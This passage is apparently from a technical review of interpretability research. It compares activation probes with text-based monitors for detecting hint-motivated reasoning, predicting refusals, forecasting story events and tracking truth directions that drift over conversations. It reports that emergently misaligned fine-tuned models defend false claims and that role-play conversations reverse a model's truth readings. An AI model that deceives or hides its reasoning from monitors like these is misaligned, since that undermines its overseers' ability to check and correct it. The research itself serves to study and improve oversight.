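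At the end of the reasoning, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and slightly for Llama. Before the reasoning, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. When the early probes also had to separate motivated runs from resistant ones, they reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. If a model usually answers correctly without a hint, the hint is usually right in aligned runs and usually wrong in motivated ones. A probe could do well by detecting that the hint is wrong, without detecting why the model followed it. GPT-5-nano could in principle use the same clue, but it had no labelled examples showing that the clue was useful.

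Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover the hinted option at successive points in the reasoning. For Qwen on MMLU, with an expert's opinion as the hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The dip in the middle of the U-shaped curve shows only that a single mid-chain token did not contain the hint in readable form, the same problem that made the linear probes fail in *Reasoning Theater*. It doesn't mean that the model forgot the hint and then remembered it, because the hint stayed in the context and attention could retrieve it at any time. An attention probe might show no dip at all. The rise at the end doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer, since probes could recover the hinted option even in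 runs where the model rejected it.

### Commitment, guess or next word

A probe that predicts the final answer may have learned to compute it from the model's representation of the question, rather than to read an answer the model has already reached. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training an attention probe on random labels, and it reached only 28%. But no probe can predict random labels for new questions, so this one would have failed even if attention probes can compute answers.

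Questions that the model gets wrong are more revealing, because a probe that solved them itself would tend to find the correct answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined such questions in Qwen3-8B, using an attention probe over the whole text so far. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. Some of these predictions came late in the chain, when the text may already have named the answer. But across all the questions, the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points before the chain had mentioned any option. This is good evidence that the probe tracked the model's own answer.

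Han and colleagues also raise another objection, that a probe may detect the option the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They recorded the activation just before the model's reasoning first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where the right one had not yet appeared. One probe correctly identified the candidate the model was about to name in 97% of cases. A second probe, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right in 22% of cases, compared with 19% by chance.

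In the Qwen3-8B experiment, by contrast, the final answer was easier to read than the next option. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. Han and colleagues also failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe reached 29% against a baseline of 27%. But the probe could use only the latest 64 tokens, so it may have missed an answer stored further back.

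A question's difficulty can help a probe predict whether an answer will be correct, but not whether it will be A or B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing correctness probes with a classifier that receives only simple features of the prompt, such as its length and subject. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) holds difficulty constant by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. Its probe, using activations from before the answer appeared, ranked the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline using token probabilities and question features. The probe must have used something besides difficulty, but that could simply be how late the answer came. In a second set of 237 pairs, the correct attempt stated its answer later than the incorrect one 78% of the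 time.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but 194 of 210 runs recommended walking. Jo then took the activations from just before the recommendation and gave them to a language model trained to answer questions about activations. This second model answered "walk" for five of six runs that went on to recommend driving, although it usually answered "drive" on unrelated texts. Six runs are very few, but they suggest that a model can lean towards one answer and still give another.

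Researchers could measure commitment more directly by stopping a chain when the probe predicts an answer with high confidence, then having the model continue from there many times. If nearly all the continuations gave the predicted answer, the rest of the original chain probably made little difference to which answer the model chose. If many gave other answers, the probe had detected only a provisional guess.

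## Whether activations predict more than an embedding of the same text

To find out whether a probe outperforms a text monitor because it uses activations, researchers have to train a text-only baseline on the same labelled examples. The closest test to this uses stories, and in it activations predict more than text embeddings only for the next event.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the activation and the embedding must cover the text up to the same character. An activation recorded at the end of a sentence contains information about that sentence, so an embedding of text that stops one sentence earlier is at a disadvantage. Both also need the same targets and the same kind of classifier, such as logistic regression. Researchers have to hold out whole texts for testing, because two points in one story share most of their words, and a classifier trained on one may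 make predictions at the other from features that identify the story.

In GPT-2, measuring token embeddings instead of final-layer activations can reverse a result. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, measured the lengths of both after three kinds of prompt: nearly empty ones such as "It is", ambiguous ones, and combinations of technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together. The technical prompts led to the longest token embeddings on average in all 20 runs, but to the shortest activations in 19 of them. Korun suggests that these prompts call for rarer words, whose stored embeddings are longer, and that the shorter activations reflect lower confidence.

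The reversal shows that the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable. But Korun generated separate texts for the two measurements, so the vectors don't come from the same words. Korun also found that treating every token as an independent observation overstated statistical significance by a factor of 4 to 16. Tokens from one output resemble each other, so the number of prompts or stories matters more than the number of tokens.

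### Predicting the next event in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) meet these conditions in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They gave four open-weight models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a long story" and kept 500 stories from each. Another language model, gpt-6-sol, marked 23,355 main events in the 2,000 stories, about 12 per story. It labelled each event by whether it changed a character's thoughts or feelings (internal), a relationship (social) or the world of the story (world-state), and an event could have several labels.

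Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the events. They agreed with the model's labels more on world-state changes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) than on internal changes (0.63).

Jung and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of each event and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. For each model, they trained the probes on 300 stories, used 100 to choose the layer and settings, and tested on the remaining 100.

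The text-only baselines used gemini-embedding-2, a text embedding model that produces 3,072 numbers. One baseline embedded the whole story so far. The other split the story at the end of each event, embedded each piece and averaged the embeddings. Both left out the prompt, which was the same for every story, and stopped at the character where the researchers had recorded the activation. Both used the same type of classifier as the probes.

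The score is average precision. To compute it for social events, for example, we rank all the test points by the predicted probability of a social event. For each point that was followed by a social event, we find the fraction of points ranked at or above it that were followed by social events. We then average these fractions. If two of four points are followed by social events and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A predictor that gives every point the same probability gets a score equal to the proportion of events with the label. The table shows the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

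| Model | Same prediction every time | Length of the story so far | Last three sentences, embedded | Better of the two main embeddings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

Activations predicted better than both main baselines in all four models, beating the better baseline by 0.04 to 0.09. As a supporting test, Jung and colleagues also used an embedding of the last three sentences. It did better than the main baselines in three models and narrowed the activations' lead to between 0.03 and 0.08. The best text predictor achieved roughly 65% to 84% of the activations' improvement over a constant prediction. The length of the story so far achieved 25% to 42% by itself, so the probes may partly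 be detecting how far the story has progressed.

In every model, activations predicted event types better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead. But they did not significantly beat both text baselines at any distance beyond the next event. Two events ahead, their lead was at most 0.03. Four events ahead, the better text embedding slightly outperformed them in three of the four models. The text also contains clues to later events, such as an unresolved quarrel, which makes later social events more likely.

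Activations may have predicted the next event better than the baselines did because they strongly reflect the words just ahead. Events were only 344 characters apart on average. If the next token is likely to open a line of dialogue, for example, a social event may be more likely to follow. None of the baselines included the model's next-token probabilities, so the study can't separate this effect from information about the coming event as a whole. The activations also had a small advantage because the researchers could choose among 40 to 64 layers.

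### Steering the stories

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the social probe's direction could change the stories. They added it to the activations from the last token of the prompt to the end of the story, at strengths in multiples of the normal variation along that direction. For comparison, they subtracted it, added a random perpendicular direction, or left the activations unchanged.

They generated 100 stories per condition with OLMo. At a strength of 16, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At 32, adding it raised the share by 26 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 33, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no main events. The random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so it does not explain the rise.

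The method failed in a pilot on Gemma with 30 stories per condition. At a strength of 8, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated. At strengths of 16 and above, all the stories degenerated. Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, so a direction that predicts well is not necessarily useful for controlling what the model writes.

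The success in OLMo is also hard to link to any particular upcoming event, because the researchers steered at every token, which could have made the whole story more about relationships. Steering towards social events also reduced the shares of internal and world-state events.

### Predicting decisions and refusals

In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Linear probes on its activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63 for a classifier using word frequencies in the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976.

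The model may therefore decide late, but for the last figure, the probe and the baseline were given different information. The baseline had only the conversation, whereas the activation at the end also reflected the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning ends with "so I should stay silent", a word-frequency classifier could learn to use that too. *Why2Speak* warns that probes at this point may recover the written explanation. The earlier, flat scores are also inconclusive, because each probe used only one token and the test covered only 196 examples.

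Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, did give their text-based predictors the model's reasoning. They tested five reasoning models on harmful requests and predicted whether each final response would be safe, which usually meant a refusal. Their probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activation at the end of the latest sentence, reduced to 50 principal components. The table shows F1 scores for s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three collections of harmful requests.

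| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess at the base rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the same task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given instructions | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Harmfulness classifier, applied to the whole reasoning | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The probe beats these baselines by a large margin, but none of them applies the same classifier to an embedding of the same text. The harmfulness classifiers judge whether the reasoning is harmful, not whether the model will refuse. ModernBERT, a text model that Chan and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, is closer to the missing comparison, but its scores varied widely between training runs. Seven computer science students also tried the task on 60 examples. Those who had seen labelled examples scored an F1 of 52, compared with 57 for those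 who hadn't, which suggests that the useful cues were hard for people to learn.

The size of the lead also depends on the measure. Unlike F1, the area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe". By that measure, the probe clearly beat the best text classifier on StrongReject for two of the five models and roughly tied with it for two others. For the fifth, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the probe scored 54 and the text classifier 61.

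Chan and colleagues also found that probes could predict the outcome before the reasoning was complete. In s1.1-7B, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The starting score came from the request alone, so part of the early success probably reflects which requests the model tends to refuse. They tested only probes here, so the result can't show that activations predict the outcome earlier than the text does.

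### Descriptions of activations in words

Another way to read activations is to have a second language model answer questions about them, as Jo did in the car-wash experiment. The second model may draw its answers from the activations, or it may recognise the original text in them and answer from its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. It compared two methods for reading activations: Patchscopes, which inserts one token's activation into a prompt, and LIT, which trains a second model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. The text-only baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral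 8B, the baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When Llama answered from the reconstructions, it again averaged 64%. So the activations contained enough of the text to explain LIT's success, even if LIT got no information from them about the model that produced them.

Li and colleagues ran a harder test, using facts that only the studied model knew. They trained that model on biographies of invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the model's activations. When they trained the second model on the same facts, accuracy rose to between 15% and 47%, depending on the method and question. But the second model was correct about as often when it received activations from a model that had never learned the facts, so its answers were coming from its own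 training.

These experiments show that a fluent, accurate description of an activation is weak evidence about the model unless a reader with only the text would have given a worse description. They used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions, so they don't show that every description of an activation is unreliable.

### Why later information need not be a plan

Even when activations reveal information better than a text embedding does, the model may not be storing that information to prepare for later tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used single activations from GPT-J-6B to predict tokens beyond the next one. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time. This was early evidence that an activation contains information about more than the next token, but it did not establish why the information is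 there.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a model's activations contain information useful for later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current token because it will help later, even if it is useless now. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this also happens to be useful later. As an example of breadcrumbs, a model writing about two former friends may represent their hostility because it affects the next verb. The same information would help a probe predict a quarrel several paragraphs later, even though the model has not planned one.

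To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Such a model can still attend to earlier tokens, but during training, errors at later tokens cannot change how it computes earlier activations. Training therefore does not reward it for preparing information for later tokens. If a myopic model predicts nearly as well as a normal one, pre-caching adds little.

They first showed that transformers can learn to pre-cache, using a numerical task in which a small transformer had to prepare values in advance to do well. In one version, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

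On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better), while a version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters), so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to the models that Jung and colleagues studied.

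Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Their myopic method appears stricter because it also prevents errors on later tokens from updating the matrices that produce the keys and values of earlier tokens. This may explain part of the larger gap.

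They add a third explanation, "circuit sharing". A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one point in a text, the model may also compute it where it isn't needed. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes could recover the state of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, though less accurately than for squares that did.

Rofin and colleagues also removed individual features from Gemma 2's activations and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The map relied less on the features whose removal mainly affected later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, at least over a few tokens, because most of the information that best predicted later tokens was already helping the model predict the next one.

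How far ahead the activations carry information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation before each output and measured how much information the compressed version shared with later tokens. For strings from an artificial grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, where an early wrong turn can make the goal unreachable, it remained comparatively high for tokens further ahead. A result about stories therefore may not hold for mathematics or code.

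### What stronger text baselines would settle

Jung and colleagues note that stronger text predictors still need to be tested. One would be a capable language model fine-tuned on the same story openings and event labels. If it matched the probe, the probe's lead over gemini-embedding-2 would show only that a fixed embedding makes the relevant information hard for a linear classifier to use.

A second model's activations would be another useful baseline. Researchers could have Qwen read OLMo's stories, train the same kind of probe on Qwen's activations, and compare its score with that of the probe on OLMo's own. Equal scores would mean that another capable model's activations can predict just as well from the same text. If the OLMo probe scored higher, OLMo's activations would make something specific to OLMo easier to decode, such as patterns in how it writes.

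Activations may predict the next event better than a text embedding only because they carry information about which words are likely to come next. Adding the model's next-token probabilities to the embedding would test this. If the activations then predicted no better than the embedding, there would be little reason to describe their earlier advantage as knowledge of the next event.

Researchers could also estimate how predictable the next event is. They could stop a story at the end of an event, have the same model continue it 100 times and count how many continuations have a social event next. If 60 do, the best possible forecast at that point is about 60%, with or without the activations. Comparing the probe and the text baselines with this limit would show how much predictable information each misses.

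## Whether a direction keeps its meaning as the text grows

Researchers usually measure activations along the same directions throughout a text. If they find a direction that separates true from false statements at the start of a conversation and still use it thousands of tokens later, they are assuming that the model still represents truth along it. Comparing points on a trajectory plot requires a similar assumption, that a position on the axes means the same thing at token 10 as at token 10,000.

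### One reading with two explanations

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Early in a conversation, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), so a researcher uses the first coordinate as the truth axis. A statement S starts at (1, 0), so its reading on that axis is 1. Much later, its activation is (−0.6, 0.8), so its reading is −0.6. Two different changes could produce this new reading.

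| Situation | Undisputed true statements | Undisputed false statements | S | S on the old axis | S on a refitted axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | – |
| Late, changed belief | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Late, changed code | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |

If the model's belief about S has changed, the axis still separates true statements from false ones, and S has moved towards the false ones. ("Belief" here means only how the model represents the statement.) If the code has changed, the model still groups S with the true statements but represents truth along a different direction. The activation for S is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at other statements.

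A uniform shift can also mislead. If every activation moved by −2 along the axis, true statements would go from 1 to −1 and false ones from −1 to −3. A cut-off at zero would then label them all false, although the axis would still separate them perfectly.

### Reversals during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed such axes mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They added yes/no questions to the end of a conversation, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. To find a factuality axis, they trained a logistic regression on 90% of a set of generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and kept the rest for testing.

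They summarised the readings as a margin. With φ for the score on the axis,

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

A negative margin means that the non-factual answers look more factual than the factual ones. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Within three turns, the margin for held-out generic questions became negative. An axis for ethical and unethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the original axis tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. So they refitted the factuality axis on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples, which required it to separate facts from falsehoods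 in both.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

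| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The generic questions came after the same long conversations, so length alone can't explain a reversal limited to the topic. This control matters because extra text changes activations whatever its content. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), padding of matched length was enough to shift the activations and make existing probes less accurate.

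Other controls varied who wrote the conversation and how it was framed. When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model had only slightly more. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. In the largest model, it appeared in nearly every layer where factuality could be read.

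Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, in which the model's representations follow the part it is playing without a lasting change in its stored knowledge. The argument between two copies supports this interpretation, because a lasting change should not reverse with every message. They also added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the margin part of the way back, which also supports the role-play interpretation.

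The axis may still track the answer that suits the current role more than it tracks factuality. Training on opposite-day examples removes only one of the ways the two can differ. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the output of a probe fitted at the first turn and then frozen also moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user's next message. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and that asking a question might itself change the role.

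### Steering at different points

A direction that changes meaning may also become unreliable for steering. Lampinen and colleagues had fitted the factuality axis to activations recorded after the answer, so they fitted another direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no conversation. A steering effect can therefore reverse, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the original factuality axis.

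Steering can also stay effective through a long answer. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to make a reasoning model express less doubt. This removed 99% to 100% of the paragraphs that began with a marker of doubt, at every position up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had little effect. Later tokens could still attend to all the earlier edited states, so the experiment does not quite test a single late intervention. To test whether the vector itself keeps its effect, researchers would need to add it only once, early in some answers and late in others.

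### Activations that depend on their history

Many tools for interpreting activations assume that directions keep their meanings and ignore the order of the tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents, for example by looking at the texts where it has a large weight.

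An SAE's training objective adds up an error and a sparsity penalty computed separately for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming that the weights at each token are independent of those at other tokens and follow the same distribution throughout the text. It also implies that an activation late in a text needs about as many directions as an early one.

Activations in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B don't fit these assumptions. Their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in, rose steadily with position. The activations from a 500-token context explained up to 80% of the variance in the next activation, whereas 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would explain only about 12% of a random vector.

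Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + new part

An attention layer computes the predictable part by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their features. An SAE then represents what remains with a few directions. Training adjusts both parts together to reconstruct the activation as accurately as possible. (Lubana and colleagues call the method "Temporal SAE" in the 2026 conference version.)

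"Predictable" is slightly misleading, because the method uses the current activation to help select the earlier ones. It finds what earlier activations can account for once the current one is known, which may be more than anyone could have predicted one token earlier.

On stories, the method explained 73% of the variance, about the same as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part, which holds the slowly changing content, made up about 76% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 11% of the variance on its own, compared with 64% for the part that was new at each token.

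The predictable part also produced much smoother paths. In conversations, its tortuosity (how much a path winds) was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the new part and for ordinary SAEs. But Lubana and colleagues measured tortuosity on UMAP plots, which distort distances, and averaging over earlier tokens smooths a path anyway.

Other tests are more informative. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAEs linked them according to the misleading one.

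The method has limits. It assumes that the new parts are independent of one another, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. In a late layer of Llama, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The method also uses the same dictionary of directions at every position, so it separates old information from new but doesn't test whether a direction's meaning has changed.

### Refitting and aligning the axes

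If a direction may change its meaning, researchers can fit a new one at each stage. Brain researchers do this systematically with a test called temporal generalisation, in which they train a decoder at each moment and test it at every other moment. If the code is stable, a decoder trained early also works late, but if the code changes while the information remains, only a decoder trained late works late. *From Thought to Action* (2025) applied this test to brain recordings during language production and found a changing code for letters.

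Language models can show the same pattern. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted a direction on words presented alone and applied it to other words within sentences. At one layer it worked almost as well as before, with a median loss of 0.004 in AUROC across 12 models. In later layers of Llama2-7B, where the word's activation held more information from the context, it did much worse than a direction fitted on words in sentences.

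In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far a truth direction turns when a relevant passage comes before a statement. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations that precede a true and a false completion, once with the passage and once without it. In four models, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The angle never reached zero, but this is weak evidence that the truth direction shared across statements moved. They averaged the angles of individual statements, and noise in each difference would keep that average above zero even if the shared direction had stayed the same.

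Refitting requires labelled examples at every stage, and long texts take a lot of compute to process. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training an attention probe on long texts, some with up to a million tokens, took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short texts had an error of 2.53% on long texts, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long texts. A better probe can therefore sometimes make refitting unnecessary.

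Refitting also removes the common scale. A score of 2 on an early axis and 1 on a late one can't show a decline, because the axes have different directions and units. For the same reason, joining points from separately fitted axes doesn't produce a meaningful trajectory.

Alignment rotates the activations from one stage onto those from another so that both use the same axes. Suppose the rows of X are early activations for a set of statements, and the rows of Y are late activations for the same statements. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R (possibly with a reflection) that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. If the code had changed in the two-coordinate example, a rotation of about 127 degrees would match the undisputed statements exactly. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses a version of this method to compare the directions that represent digits in different contexts.

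*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that this method needs matching examples and assumes that the two stages differ by a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles. A rotation in thousands of dimensions is very flexible. Vectors in such a space are often nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can carry any set of perpendicular directions onto any other, so a few hundred pairs may match closely even if they have nothing in common. Researchers should therefore test the alignment on statements they did not use to fit it. They should also leave the disputed statements out of the fit, because the rotation may otherwise cancel out the change they want to measure.

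### Distinguishing a changed belief from a changed code

The most direct test is to refit or align the truth axis late in the conversation using only undisputed statements, confirm that it works on other undisputed statements, and then use it to classify the disputed one. If the disputed statement now falls among the false statements, the model represents it differently than it did earlier. The old axis had become unreliable if the statement still falls among the true ones.

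Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, but they studied changes caused by fine-tuning rather than by a growing text. They used three models in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, had produced broader misbehaviour. They scored false statements denying historical atrocities on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true statement is 1.

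| Model | Cosine between old and new truth directions | Rise on refitted axis | Rise on original axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The truth direction turned considerably, so the model's encoding of truth changed. But the activations for false statements also moved towards those for true ones on both axes, so the turn can't be the whole explanation. The size of that movement is less certain, since in Qwen 3 it was three times as large on the original axis as on the other.

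The scale can matter as much as the direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to adopt historical characters, then measured how much more the characters' false beliefs had risen than other false statements on the same topics. The difference was 0.04 on the original axis and scale, 0.20 on a refitted axis, and 0.39 on the original axis with the 0 and 1 points reset for the trained model.

They also tested whether the models stood by false claims. They made a model state a claim, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The misaligned Llama model defended its claims 56% of the time and reasoned consistently with them 82% of the time. Llama models that had only been fine-tuned on a character's answers did so 14% and 35% of the time, and their truth readings had hardly changed. But behavior and truth readings don't always agree. The misaligned models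 also defended ordinary false statements whose readings had barely moved, which suggests some general tendency to defend whatever they have stated.

Prompting a model to play a historical character also had little effect on its truth readings, which seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues took readings from statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues took them from answers in the model's own turn. This difference seems unlikely to explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The studies also used different models, probes and conversations, which may explain the conflict, but neither study isolates the cause.

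In Gemma, the stable margin for generic questions is evidence against an overall change in how the model represents factuality. It doesn't rule out a change limited to one topic, because science questions may not show how the model represents statements about chakras. A better reference set would contain undisputed statements on the same topic, such as which part of the body a tradition associates with each chakra. If an axis refitted on these statements still placed the disputed claims on the wrong side, a change in representation would be unlikely to explain the result. Researchers could then ask questions that depend on the claims, within the conversation and after telling the model to drop the role, to find out whether the change in how it treats the claims lasts.

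## Whether the model uses the structure that a plot shows

Even an axis that keeps its meaning throughout a text may have no effect on what the model writes. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a given context if it causally affects the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that always have the same value, and the model's output depends only on the first. A probe could read the value from either coordinate, and no plot could show which one the model uses. To find out, researchers have to change one coordinate during a run while leaving the other alone, and see whether the output changes.

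### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers could use the update function to work out the mechanism in the recurrent networks with line attractors, but in transformers they mostly rely on three interventions.

| Intervention | What researchers do | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove a direction, or switch off a part such as an attention head | The behaviour depends on that direction or part | Whether the removal also damaged something else |
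| Steering | Add a chosen vector to the activations | The vector can change the output | Whether the model relies on that direction in ordinary runs |
| Activation patching | Replace an activation with one from another run | Something in the replaced activation affects the output | Which part of the activation matters |

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching to study how models complete rhyming couplets. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" or in "fear". The procedure has three steps:

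1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the activation at a chosen token and layer.
2. Run it on the "fright" prompt, but put the saved activation in place of the one at the same token and layer.
3. Let the model write the second line and check whether it rhymes with "fear".

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme from single activations. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break after the first line than at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced one token's activations at all layers with those from another prompt. The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme.

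| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

All three models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but it clearly influenced the rhyme only in Gemma. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma, patching the last word changed the rhyme up to about layer 30, and patching the line break changed it after that. Patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. This doesn't prove that they never use the line break, because the original rhyming word was still in the context and may have outweighed the replacement. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

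Any large change to the activations can disturb the output, so interventions need controls. Ma and Rui also replaced the last word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. With either replacement, the "fear" rhyme almost never appeared, so the disturbance alone did not produce it.

The usual control for steering is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. The lengths must match because a longer vector usually has more effect, whatever its direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction, so adding one hardly changes the activation along the few directions that the model uses. A steering vector can therefore easily outperform this control. A stricter control is a vector computed in the same way as the steering vector but from shuffled labels,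 then rescaled to the same length.

### Words on a hidden grid

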